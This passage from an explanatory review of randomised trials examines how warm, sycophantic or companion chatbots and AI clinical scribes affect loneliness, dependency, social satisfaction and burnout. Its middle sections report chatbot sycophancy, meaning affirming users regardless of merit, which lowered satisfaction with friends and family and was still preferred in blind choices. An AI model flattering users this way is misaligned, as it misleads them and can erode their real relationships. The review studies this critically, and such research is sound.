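| How helpful it is (0–100) | +0.22 | −1.85 to 2.29 |
| Mood after a conversation (0–100) | +2.53 | 1.37 to 3.69 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +5.83 | 3.20 to 8.46 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD | −0.05 to 0.05 |
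| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD | −0.02 to 0.10 |

The difference in engagement ratings shrank over time, which the monthly averages don't show. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cool ones. Slightly more than half of the change came from people getting used to a chatbot they had found dull, a primacy effect that A/B testers worry about. The rest came from the novelty of the warm versions wearing off. The difference in helpfulness ratings did not change in a similar way.

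Participants found the chatbot most appealing at a moderate warmth dose of 0.5 and less appealing at the full dose, and most measures of attachment to it followed the same pattern. A trial comparing only the warmest and coolest versions would have missed this peak and understated how much tone can matter. The researchers also had another model score 100 commercial and open models on the same scale of warmth. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to a dose of about 0.28, and scores had risen by almost a point a year on a 10-point scale since 2023. If the trend continued, newer models would be near the dose that participants found most appealing.

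The helpfulness row suggests that a tutor or coding assistant that adds jokes and personal remarks may be rated more likeable without users finding it more useful. But the people in the trial were discussing their feelings or government policy, and a pupil stuck on an equation may have less patience for a chatbot's personal remarks.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a person can keep pursuing something she enjoys less and less. Severe addictions are the extreme case, and checking a phone every few minutes without enjoying it may be a mild one. Kirk and colleagues measured liking with ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, for which participants rated each Friday how sad they were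 that the week's conversations had finished.

Separation distress averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It also rose in every group over the month, by about 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with warmer versions, even as the warm versions became less engaging. Over the same period, people felt less understood by the chatbot, and this decline was also faster with warmer versions. This is roughly what one would expect if how much people wanted to use the chatbot no longer matched how much they liked it.

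However, the final week drove the rise in distress. In earlier weeks, participants who felt sad on Friday could look forward to Monday, but in the last week the conversations were ending for good, so the question was in effect a different one. This doesn't affect the average gap between warm and cool, since both groups faced the same ending, but the evidence for steadily growing attachment is weaker than the four-week trend suggests. The test for a faster rise at warmer doses also only just reached significance.

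To avoid relying on questionnaires alone, the researchers offered participants a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, which took extra time. About 44% did. In a second study, 1,506 other people had a single session with the chatbot, and their odds of saying goodbye were half as high, which implies that about 28% did. Participants in both studies came from the same pool, but they were not randomly assigned to one study or the other. Politeness and the habit of finishing a paid task may also account for some goodbyes. People with the warm versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than those with the cool ones.

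The strongest evidence on wanting probably comes from people's intentions to seek AI companionship in future. These intentions were almost 6 points higher among people who had spent the month with a warm version, after adjustment for their initial intentions. In the second study, which also assigned the dose at random, a single session with a warm version had no detectable effect on these intentions a month later. Some effects on what people want may therefore appear only after repeated use, and a test of one conversation would miss them.

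Averages can hide opposite trends among individuals, so the researchers also sorted participants by how their liking and wanting of the chatbot changed. Both rose in 45% of participants and fell in 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. About 25% of people who got a warm version fell into this last group, compared with about 21% of those who got a cool one, or one extra person for every 23. For a warm version combined with emotional topics, it was one extra person for every 11.

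These results call for caution because the tests looked only for an increase. In an ordinary two-sided test, the result for warmth would be right at the usual significance threshold. The sorting also relies on separation distress, which jumped in the final week. About a fifth of the people who used the cool versions showed the same pattern, so much of it has little to do with warmth.

### Well-being after four weeks

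Conversations with a warm version lifted mood by 0.12 of a point less with each session, a decline of more than 2 points over the month. For emotional health, the interval excludes a difference of more than 0.05 SD in either direction between warm and cool versions. Estimated social health was slightly better with the warm versions, and the interval excludes all but a tiny harm from them relative to the cool ones.

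These limits are much tighter than most psychological studies achieve, but they apply to a small amount of conversation. Twenty sessions of 5 to 10 minutes add up to 100 to 200 minutes in a month, too little to displace much contact with friends. A warm chatbot on the open market might keep people talking for hours. Because the trial held everyone to roughly the same time, it couldn't detect harm from a more appealing product taking up more of the day. Kirk and colleagues think that displacement of healthier activities is a more likely mechanism than direct harm.

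The topic of conversation mattered more than the chatbot's manner. After a month, people who had discussed their emotional and personal lives had emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who had debated policy (95% interval −0.11 to −0.01). They also found the chatbot less helpful on average, and came to rely on it more. Topic area was assigned at random, so the conversations caused the difference in emotional health. The effect is very small for any individual, and because it is a comparison between the two groups, it could mean either that emotional conversations made people slightly worse off or that policy debates made them slightly better off.

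The researchers tried to tell these apart by comparing the month-long participants with people who had a single session. Emotional health was 0.09 SD higher among the policy debaters than in the single-session group, while people who had emotional conversations differed from that group by only 0.01 SD (−0.04 to 0.07). On this reading, talking to the chatbot about feelings did no harm, but people missed the benefit of doing something better with the time.

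That reading depends on the comparison between studies, which is again not randomised. It also holds only if political argument with a chatbot is good for people. That may be true, but the month-long participants were also paid to follow a daily routine, and 93% of them said they enjoyed the study. The routine alone could have improved their emotional health, and the emotional conversations may then have reduced that benefit. The published interval for the 0.09 SD result, 0.08 to 0.25, is so lopsided that it is probably a misprint, which makes it hard to judge how precise the estimate is.

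The result does not settle how self-help and companion products affect their users, because the trial used a general-purpose model from 2024 with no training in therapy, and the participants had not come looking for help. The trial does show that discussing personal problems with a chatbot every day does not necessarily benefit people, even when they find the conversations appealing at first.

Over a month of short sessions, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations had no effect on participants' emotional or social health. Participants easily noticed the memory, but it had little effect on their ratings or attachment. Personalisation largely didn't make the tool more compelling, though many product teams expect it to.

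### Flattery and the people around the user

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used five studies to examine how sycophancy, one component of warmth, affects people's relationships with friends and family. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm the user's views whether or not that is warranted. The researchers varied it while keeping tone, format and conversational style the same.

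The first three studies involved at most one conversation. When 228 people imagined getting advice on a personal situation, they wanted understanding and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI system. Another 391 people then discussed such a situation with a chatbot. Those who used a sycophantic version reported receiving more understanding (0.54 SD) and validation (0.73 SD) than those who used a neutral one, but no more practical information. In the third study, 592 people had a similar conversation and then thought about raising the same matter with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make this person understand (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough (0.26 SD).

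This last result suggests how people could lose contact with others, since a woman who feels she has talked enough about her boss may not ring her sister. The three-week study tested this by randomly assigning 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. All three chatbots ran on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which came several months before the update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy. For the neutral chatbot, the model answered normally, and a second step removed anything that validated or affirmed the user.

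The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ detectably in how much time they spent with other people (−0.03 SD), but the sycophantic group was less satisfied with its real-world social interactions, rating its satisfaction at 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues report this as an effect of 0.20 SD. The sycophantic group also came closer to treating the chatbot as equal to friends and family for personal advice. The neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 of a point, while the gap in the sycophantic group was 0.13.

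A survey that counted hours with friends would have missed this effect. A general measure of mood would have missed it too, because the three versions didn't differ in their effect on emotional well-being. The product changes what people expect of each other, which is the third route listed for the homework app. A patient with a small, supportive circle could see the same people as before and enjoy it less.

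The size of the effect is uncertain. With about 340 people in each group, the margin of error on a simple comparison is about 0.15 SD either way, so the true effect could plausibly be 0.05 or 0.35 SD. Social satisfaction was one of several exploratory outcomes, but the researchers had listed it in advance and corrected for multiple comparisons. For weekly measures, they divided the difference by the spread of people's averages over the study. That spread is narrower than the spread in a single week, so the effect would be a little smaller on the more usual scale.

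Ibrahim and colleagues attribute about 41% of the difference in satisfaction to the narrower gap between feeling understood by the chatbot and feeling understood by people. This estimate has the same weakness as the link between usage and loneliness in the ChatGPT trial, because the researchers randomised the chatbot's behaviour but not how understood participants felt. A disappointing week with friends could by itself have made a participant feel both less understood by them and less satisfied with their company.

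The trial can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered social satisfaction or the neutral one raised it, because the group without a chatbot took only the first and last surveys, and social satisfaction was measured in the weekly ones. The neutral group scored 5.70 and the sycophantic group 5.51. If people without a chatbot would have scored 5.70, the sycophantic version caused the whole difference, but if they would have scored 5.51, it had no effect and three weeks with the neutral version improved people's social lives. People with and without a chatbot reported how well others understood them at the start and end, but the main results don't compare them on this measure either. The headline finding that sycophantic AI makes contact with people less satisfying is therefore only relative to using a neutral chatbot.

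About 16% of people with a chatbot did not finish all 12 conversations, while 10% of people without one did not complete the two surveys. This gap in dropout rates, known as differential attrition, could bias any comparison between the two groups. Dropout rates were similar across the three chatbot versions, so dropout does not appear to undermine the comparison of the sycophantic version with the neutral one.

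The researchers also chose topics on which flattery could do damage. Participants discussed possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People seldom discuss such things with a note-taking app or a coding assistant, where any flattery would be about their notes or code. A homework tutor might fall in between. If it praises every essay, a pupil could start to find her teacher's comments harsh, but no trial has tested this.

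Kirk and colleagues found no detectable harm to social health from their warmer chatbots, which were also more sycophantic. That result is compatible with the fall in social satisfaction because the two trials measured different things. Their British trial's measure of social health combined loneliness with the number of people someone sees and can confide in, and a person can enjoy her friends' company slightly less without becoming lonely or losing any friends. Half the British participants also debated policy rather than discussing their lives. Neither trial ran for longer than about a month, so it is unknown whether lower satisfaction eventually leads people to see their friends less.

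### First impressions and later welfare

In their last study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to all three versions, unlabeled and in random order, and pick the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was picked by 54.6%, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely than the others to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. A developer who collected preferences this way would choose the version that left people less satisfied with their social lives after three weeks.

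First-session ratings can poorly predict what the same people will think of the product later. In the British trial, the warm chatbots' engagement advantage was almost three times as large on the first day as on the twentieth. The warm versions were still ahead on the twentieth day, though, so a team choosing by engagement would have made the same choice on either day. The American trial shows even less sign of fading appeal. Over the three weeks, participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, and its lead over the neutral one on this measure grew.

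The other failure is that ratings of a chatbot leave out the rest of a person's life, however long the test runs. A team that had asked only about the conversations would have had more reason to launch the sycophantic version after three weeks than after one session.

People in Britain preferred warm chatbots to cool ones, but emotional and social health ended up about the same with both. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, neither the mode nor the kind of conversation made a significant difference. These findings don't justify concluding that people like what is bad for them. High ratings in a first session can be followed by welfare that is a little worse or no different, and a developer can't tell which from the ratings.

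For a tutor or a coding tool, asking whether an answer helped is probably better than asking whether the user liked it, since a warmer chatbot raised liking but did not change helpfulness ratings. But in the British trial, helpfulness ratings for emotional conversations fell by 0.28 of a point per session relative to political ones, so a single early rating would have overstated how helpful a self-help product was.

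## Trials that compare a chatbot with a person, another activity or nothing

Pupils whom a trial keeps off the homework app still have homework to do, and what the trial measures depends on how they do it. Suppose four groups of pupils start the year with an average loneliness score of 18.0 on the UCLA scale, which runs from 8 to 32, with an SD of 6 points. The scores below are invented.

| Pupils do their homework with | Start | End | Compared with them, app users end up |
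|---|---|---|---|
| The app | 18.0 | 17.4 | – |
| Nobody | 18.0 | 18.6 | 0.2 SD less lonely |
| A textbook with worked answers | 18.0 | 17.4 | No different |
| A classmate chosen at random | 18.0 | 16.2 | 0.2 SD lonelier |

The app users have the same scores in every comparison, but the app's measured effect depends on what the other group does. The app is helpful compared with working alone, makes no difference compared with using a textbook and is harmful compared with working with a classmate.

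The right comparison for the school's decision is what its pupils would do without the app, which is usually a mixture of activities. If 50% would work alone, 30% would use the textbook and 20% would work with a classmate, the app makes the average pupil 0.06 SD less lonely. In a school where 20% would work alone, 30% would use the textbook and 50% would work with a classmate, the same app makes the average pupil 0.06 SD lonelier.

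### Relief within fifteen minutes

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes with an AI companion, in a text chat with another participant, on YouTube, or alone with no device. In another group, the chatbot posed as a human. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale just before and after.

| Fifteen minutes spent | People analysed | Loneliness before | Change |
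|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, with no device | 58 | 41.2 | +4.9 |
| On YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | −3.1 |
| Texting with another person | 46 | 38.4 | −7.1 |
| Texting with the AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | −6.8 |

The companion has an advantage of 11.7 points over sitting alone, but about 40% of that comes from the people who sat alone getting lonelier. Its advantage over YouTube is 3.7 points, which could be due to chance, because the paper's test statistics imply a margin of error of about 4.7 points either way. The paper's best-known result is that the companion and the human partner did about equally well. But the margin of error on that comparison is about 6.6 points, almost as large as the whole drop in loneliness, so the companion could be a good deal better or worse than a stranger.

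The researchers also excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check that many people seem to have misread. They report similar results with those people included.

Two larger experiments give firmer evidence that the companion reduces loneliness somewhat. In one, 1,381 people spent 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 points with a formal assistant that helped with any topic but offered no emotional responses. It didn't change significantly with a chatbot that would only do grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. In the other, 713 people answered the loneliness questions only after the chat, so an earlier questionnaire couldn't have put the subject in their minds. Those who talked to the companion scored 11.3 points lower than those who used the limited chatbot, a difference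 of 0.40 SD.

The assistant and the limited chatbot are the closest things in these trials to a single-purpose tool. The assistant's 2.1 points amount to 0.07 SD. The comparison is artificial because people don't normally spend 15 minutes trying to converse with a single-purpose tool, but it suggests that a tutor or a coding tool has little effect on how lonely a user feels in the moment. If such a tool does affect loneliness, it is more likely to do so by displacing other activities.

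### How long the relief lasts

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long experiment. One group talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day, while a control group only rated their loneliness once a day, which took about a minute and a half. The companion group's loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after. Their scores after a session were also about 5 points lower than the control group's.

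People seem to have felt better for a while after each chat and then returned to about where they would have been anyway. If the relief had lasted until the next day, the companion group should have started later sessions less lonely than the control group. But the control group's published averages on the second, third and fifth days were 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1, close to the companion group's average before a session.

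Loneliness also fell by about 1.4 points a day in the control group, which had no chatbot. The researchers suggest that people may have taken the daily check-ins as a sign that someone cared. Without a control group, this decline could easily have been mistaken for a benefit of the companion that grew over the week.

More people dropped out of the companion group (23%) than the control group (14%), but the researchers found similar results when they included the dropouts.

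The abstract of the 2024 working paper describes the companion as consistently reducing loneliness over a week. The abstract of the version in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), instead describes "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", wording that fits the data better.

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested more directly whether the effects of daily chats accumulate. They measured loneliness before the study and on day 15, after two weeks of a daily activity. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that they randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, text a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry. Gizmodo's *Lonely People Are Better Off Texting Strangers Than Messaging a Chatbot* gives the number of students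 as "nearly 300" and 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* gives it as 300, both probably rounded from 296.

Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person and by about 2% among both those who texted the chatbot Sam and those who kept a journal, 404 Media reports. Only the drop with a human partner was significant. Positive mood and perceived isolation followed the same pattern, according to a summary of the study by Metko. However, students reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after journaling.

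With about 99 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.3 to 0.4 SD, depending on how well starting scores predicted final ones. It could therefore have missed a small difference between Sam and a diary in either direction. But the trial makes it unlikely that two weeks with a supportive chatbot greatly reduces first-year students' loneliness.

### Replika and word games

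*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) used a control activity that matched the chatbot more closely than a one-sentence diary entry, which takes far less time than a conversation. The researchers randomly assigned 183 adults either to text with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play New York Times word games such as Wordle. Participants did their assigned activity for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days and uploaded screenshots as proof. Both activities involve typing alone in an app that offers rewards and advertises subscriptions, but only Replika holds a conversation.

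Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. This makes a large effect unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a small one. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, and no adjustment for starting scores, it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.45 SD. It would have detected a true effect of 0.1 SD only about one time in ten.

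The groups did differ in how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to. On a scale from 1 to 5, Replika users averaged 1.95 after a week and word-game players 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks, but there was no significant difference on day 21. Replika may have made people keener to see others or left them feeling that something was missing, and the questions can't distinguish between the two. The result could also be due to chance, because the researchers compared the groups on five measures at several points in time.

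Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had continued their activity. Of the 65 Replika users who replied, 14 had (22%), compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players (62%). Six Replika users and 26 word-game players were still doing so when surveyed. The paper gives the total number of replies as 133, but the two groups add up to 130.

By this measure, Replika was much less habit-forming than the games. But the choice of comparison matters here too, because Wordle was already a daily habit for many people, and few apps would seem habit-forming by comparison. Researchers had also assigned the participants to use Replika, and someone who downloads it because she is lonely may find it harder to stop using.

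### What users think the chatbot did

Although Replika had no detectable effect overall, some users thought it had affected their social lives. Guingrich and Graziano's proposed explanation for why users differed centres on anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities such as feelings or consciousness to something that isn't human.

On the first day, before anyone had used Replika, the researchers asked participants how much they wanted company. Those who wanted it more later saw Replika as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported that it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the association between wanting company and reported impact passed through anthropomorphism, or seeing Replika as human. Each extra point of wanting company went with 0.54 of a point more anthropomorphism,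 and each point of anthropomorphism went with 0.30 of a point more reported impact. The product of the two is 0.16, a little over half of the total association of 0.29.

Guingrich and Graziano suggest that people who treat a chatbot as a person practise social habits with it and carry them over to other people. They may be right, but they didn't randomise the proposed cause, and neither did Ibrahim and colleagues in their sycophancy trial. General enthusiasm for AI could lead someone both to see a mind in Replika and to credit it with improving their friendships.

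The results for word-game players give some reason to suspect something of this kind. Players who rated their game one point higher on human qualities also rated its effect on their relationships 0.31 points higher, almost the same as for Replika. Some people may give higher ratings whatever the question. However, wanting company was linked to anthropomorphism only with Replika.

This analysis also uses participants' beliefs about Replika's effect as its outcome. In a separate questionnaire on social health, the researchers asked people about their friendships and family without asking how Replika affected them. Anthropomorphism had no significant relationship with those scores. A company that asks its users whether its product has improved their relationships could get encouraging answers even if nothing has changed.

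Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, found a similar gap between a chatbot's apparent influence and its effect on well-being. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies and interests.

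Two to three weeks later, about 75% of people who had discussed a problem with the chatbot said they had followed its advice. In the control group, who had discussed hobbies, 59.5% said they had followed its suggestions. People weren't noticeably more cautious when the stakes were higher, and they reported following even advice with serious consequences more than 60% of the time. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have said yes because they thought the researchers hoped to hear it.

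To measure well-being, the researchers combined ten questionnaires into a single score.

| When | Advice group minus hobby group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Two to three weeks later | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

Luettgau and colleagues summarise the first row by saying that personal advice temporarily reduced well-being. The reduction is relative to the control group, so people didn't necessarily leave the conversation feeling worse than when they arrived. The researchers think talking about hobbies cheered people up for a while. Kirk and colleagues found a similarly small gap after a month between people who discussed their feelings and people who debated policy.

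Every group talked to GPT-4o, so the trial can't show whether a person with a problem at work would be better off asking a chatbot, asking a friend or going for a walk. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group moved into the clinical range on a short screening test for depression or anxiety and got reliably worse, but the trial also can't show how many of them would have deteriorated without a chatbot.

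People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, by 0.11 on the combined score at the follow-up. Among people who had only talked about their hobbies, those who followed the chatbot's suggestions also improved more than those who didn't, by 0.17. People who are ready to make a change are probably more likely both to follow advice of any kind and to feel better a few weeks later. A company that sells career advice therefore couldn't use the 0.11 difference as proof that its product works for anyone who uses it properly.

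The researchers randomised whether the chatbot could see personal details that participants had given. When it could, 77.7% of participants followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it couldn't, and well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 higher. Even so, people who received personalised advice gained no lasting benefit over people who had talked about hobbies. An advice app whose target metric was how often users followed its suggestions would count this as a clear success.

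### Why the trials disagree

De Freitas and colleagues found a chatbot about as good as a human partner, while Li and colleagues found one about as good as a diary. The trials differ in when they measured loneliness, what the comparison group did and who took part.

Studies disagree about whether chatbots help at all mostly because they measured the effects at different times. De Freitas and colleagues detected the benefit within minutes of a chat, whereas Li's team measured loneliness after two weeks. The most persuasive evidence comes from within individual studies, where the people and the chatbot stay the same. In the week-long experiment, loneliness dropped after each session but began the next day no lower than in the control group. Li's students got some relief from negative mood but ended no less lonely than the students who kept a journal. The two groups in the British advice trial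 differed right after the conversation but not at the follow-up.

The chatbot's short-term benefit in De Freitas's experiments probably would have remained with a different control activity. Keeping a diary lets people open up about themselves and watching YouTube distracts them, but according to the abstract of the published version, neither self-disclosure nor distraction alone explains why the chatbot worked. So the chatbot may well beat a diary in the first few minutes and still be no better after two weeks.

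Timing is a weaker explanation for why a human partner matched the chatbot in one trial and beat it in the other, because the two trials used very different human partners. In the 15-minute experiment, the partner was an anonymous online worker whom the participant would never meet. Li's students texted another first-semester student at the same university. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, adds that the partners met briefly face to face before texting, and that a third of the students in this group exchanged contact details at the end. Many of the partners were probably becoming friends by the second week, although the press described them as random strangers.

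Li's team also found that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, and that students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards a person. The researchers suspect that people need to give support as well as receive it. This is plausible, but a fellow student can also invite someone to a study group, and the trial can't separate the two explanations. A useful follow-up would pair students for two weeks with a friendly person at a distant university whom they would never meet. If loneliness still fell, the conversation itself would be the cause.

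The homework app might take the place of classmates, so a trial that compared it with 15 minutes of messages from an anonymous online worker could find no difference and still miss the loss of a friendship that would have grown out of a shared maths problem. A doctor's note-taking software mostly replaces typing, so the old way of writing notes is a reasonable comparison.

Differences between the participants explain less of why De Freitas's and Li's results differ. The online adults who used Replika for three weeks were more like De Freitas's participants than Li's students were, but their loneliness didn't change significantly compared with a control group either. Li's students also had some room to become less lonely. Most weren't very lonely to begin with, as Petrova points out, but students from the same population became less lonely when they texted a person.

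Lonelier people may still benefit more. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that in De Freitas's experiments, people who were lonelier before using the chatbot felt less lonely afterward. Some of this drop could occur without the chatbot, because people who score unusually high once tend to score closer to the average the next time. A fair test would compare them with equally lonely people in a control group.

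None of the four teams specifically recruited isolated people. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the student study, told UBC News that AI companions could be valuable for people such as isolated elderly adults, who have fewer chances to meet others than students do. For a widower who sees nobody most days, the alternative to a chatbot may be much closer to sitting alone than to texting a new classmate. The chatbot could then be an improvement for him even if it works exactly as it did for the students.

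## Studies of narrow tools for work, care and self-help

Hospitals now buy software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then checks. Like the homework app, these AI scribes do one job, and hospitals want a measurable result from them, which is less time spent on notes. Two randomised trials also asked clinicians how they felt, so that time can be compared with a broader outcome.

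### Minutes saved and exhaustion relieved

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to spend two months using Microsoft's DAX Copilot, using a rival product called Nabla, or working as usual. The target metric was time spent writing notes, and surveys covered burnout, task load and work exhaustion.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a 24-week trial in Wisconsin in which 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used a scribe made by Abridge. Everyone eventually got the scribe, in random order. In this stepped-wedge design, people still waiting serve as a control group for those who have started, and researchers also compare each person's later answers with their earlier ones. The main outcomes were burnout and professional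 fulfilment, and note-writing time was a secondary outcome.

The table shows each scribe's effect compared with usual practice. Both exhaustion scales span four points, but the Wisconsin one also includes questions about feeling disengaged from work. The Wisconsin figures come from a summary in Xi (2026), *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*.

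| Scribe | Time writing notes (95% interval) | Exhaustion or burnout (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| DAX Copilot | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) |
| Nabla | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |
| Abridge | −0.36 hours a day (−0.55 to −0.17) | −0.44 (−0.62 to −0.25) |

Physicians with DAX reported at least as much relief as those with Nabla, although DAX saved them no detectable time. A hospital that compared the two products only on time saved would have missed this. Perhaps the relief comes from not having to type and listen at once. In interviews after the Wisconsin trial, clinicians said they felt less mental strain and paid more attention to the patient.

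A less flattering explanation is that the physicians knew who had been given a scribe. Someone who has wanted help with paperwork for years may report less burnout out of goodwill once her employer provides it, even if she spends just as long on notes. Researchers could check for this by also asking about something a scribe shouldn't change, such as satisfaction with pay. If that improved too, goodwill would probably explain part of the reported relief.

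The physicians in the two-product trial used their scribes in only about 30% of visits. If Nabla saved time only in those visits, its average saving of 9.5% means that it cut note-writing time in them by about a third. In Wisconsin the median clinician used the scribe for 71% of notes, which may be one reason the effect on burnout was larger there. But the Wisconsin trial admitted only people willing to use the technology, who may also have had the most to gain.

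The investigators' slides for the Wisconsin study give an SD of 0.96 for burnout at the start, which is probably 0.69 with the digits swapped. The printed figure is larger than the SD in any of the three groups that made up the sample (0.80, 0.65 and 0.56), and recomputing the overall SD from the groups gives 0.69. If the SD was 0.69, the scribe lowered burnout by about 0.64 SD, a large effect.

Professional fulfilment rose by only 0.14 of a point, or about 0.19 SD. The p-value was 0.04, but the researchers had split the usual 5% threshold between their two main outcomes, so this didn't count as significant. They had designed the trial to detect effects of 0.44 SD. Scribes may well make work a little more fulfilling, and 66 people may have been too few to establish it.

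Time at home matters most for a spillover, but the evidence on it is weaker. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) reports an average reduction of 30 minutes in work outside working hours. However, adjusting everyone's figures to an eight-hour day had produced some extreme values. When Afshar and Baumann dropped the top 3% of observations, the saving shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer significant. The saving in note-writing time survived a similar check almost unchanged. So the scribe probably makes notes quicker to write, but it is much less clear that it reduces clinicians' work outside working hours.

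Larger studies without a control group report bigger improvements. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a study of 263 clinicians at six US health systems, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. UCSF DoC-IT's *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* reports a fall from 51% to 29%. Clinicians may sign up for a scribe when their workload is at its worst, and some would have felt better a month later anyway.

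The systematic review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* found 13 studies of AI scribes that measured workload or burnout. The best evidence came from two randomised trials. The review pooled the burnout results and calculated prediction intervals, which estimate the range of effects to expect in a new setting. Those intervals included zero, so a hospital that buys a scribe can't count on less burnout, even if the average effect is beneficial.

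### What burnout leaves out

Burnout questionnaires only cover work. Suppose a doctor who lives alone gets an AI scribe and starts leaving the clinic at six instead of seven. Her burnout score improves because she is less exhausted and resents her job less. She also gets home an hour earlier, and whether she is more satisfied with her life depends on how she spends that hour, which the score doesn't measure.

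A scribe's effect on a doctor's burnout isn't enough to work out its effect on her life satisfaction. Suppose the correlation between burnout and life satisfaction among doctors is −0.5. A fall in burnout of 0.64 SD would imply a rise in life satisfaction of 0.32 SD only if the whole correlation exists because burnout makes people less satisfied with their lives. But an unhappy marriage or chronic pain can cause both burnout and dissatisfaction, and a scribe wouldn't change either. The true effect on life satisfaction could be close to zero, or even negative if the clinic filled the time saved with more patients.

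Job satisfaction has the same limitation, and it can also rise because a person's life outside work has got worse. Someone who has lost touch with friends may value colleagues more and rate their job higher.

Some work scales partly measure what the product is designed to improve. The Mini-Z, a ten-item burnout and workplace survey, includes a question on whether there is enough time for documentation. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a small study at a cancer centre in which the total score rose from 33.3 to 35.9, a change that wasn't significant. The score for documentation time rose from 2.1 to 3.6, which accounts for 1.5 of the 2.6 points. A scribe is almost certain to improve that score. Lukac and colleagues also used the Mini-Z and found gains of 2.7 to 2.8 points with the two scribes. Without the scores for each question, one can't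 tell how much of those gains came from anything other than documentation.

The word "well-being" also has several different meanings in this literature. In the survey study *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout*, the share of clinicians at Emory Healthcare who reported that their documentation practice had a positive effect on their well-being rose from 1.6% to 32.3%. A clinician could report this effect even while her life overall was going badly. In *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, clinicians scored 4.7 on a wellbeing scale from 0 to 6 when an AI tool supported their patient assessments, compared with 3.8 when they had the usual referral information. They were rating their energy, confidence and stress in connection with those assessments. Both measures are reasonable for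 a work tool, but neither measures life satisfaction.

The Wisconsin trial came nearest to measuring a spillover. Clinicians answered questions about the negative impact of work on their meaningful relationships, and Xi reports that this impact decreased with the scribe. This encouraging result fits the idea that less paperwork leaves people with more patience for their families. However, like the Replika users, the clinicians had to judge the cause themselves, and a count of family dinners that week would have been a better test.

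A user's burnout score also doesn't measure how the tool affects other people. Since the trial, UW Health has expanded the AI scribe to 556 clinicians, and the number using a remote human scribe has dropped from 250 to 35. The health system counts this as a saving of $4.4 million. A hospital assessing the tool's overall effects would also want to know what happened to the human scribes it replaced.

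### Office work and the hours afterwards

Tang and colleagues (2023), in *No Person Is an Island*, surveyed 166 engineers at a Taiwanese biomedical company over three weeks and asked about life after work. Engineers who worked with AI more often were lonelier, slept worse and drank more after work, but they also helped their colleagues more. The researchers suggest that working with a machine leaves people short of company, and that some respond by seeking out colleagues while others remain lonely after work.

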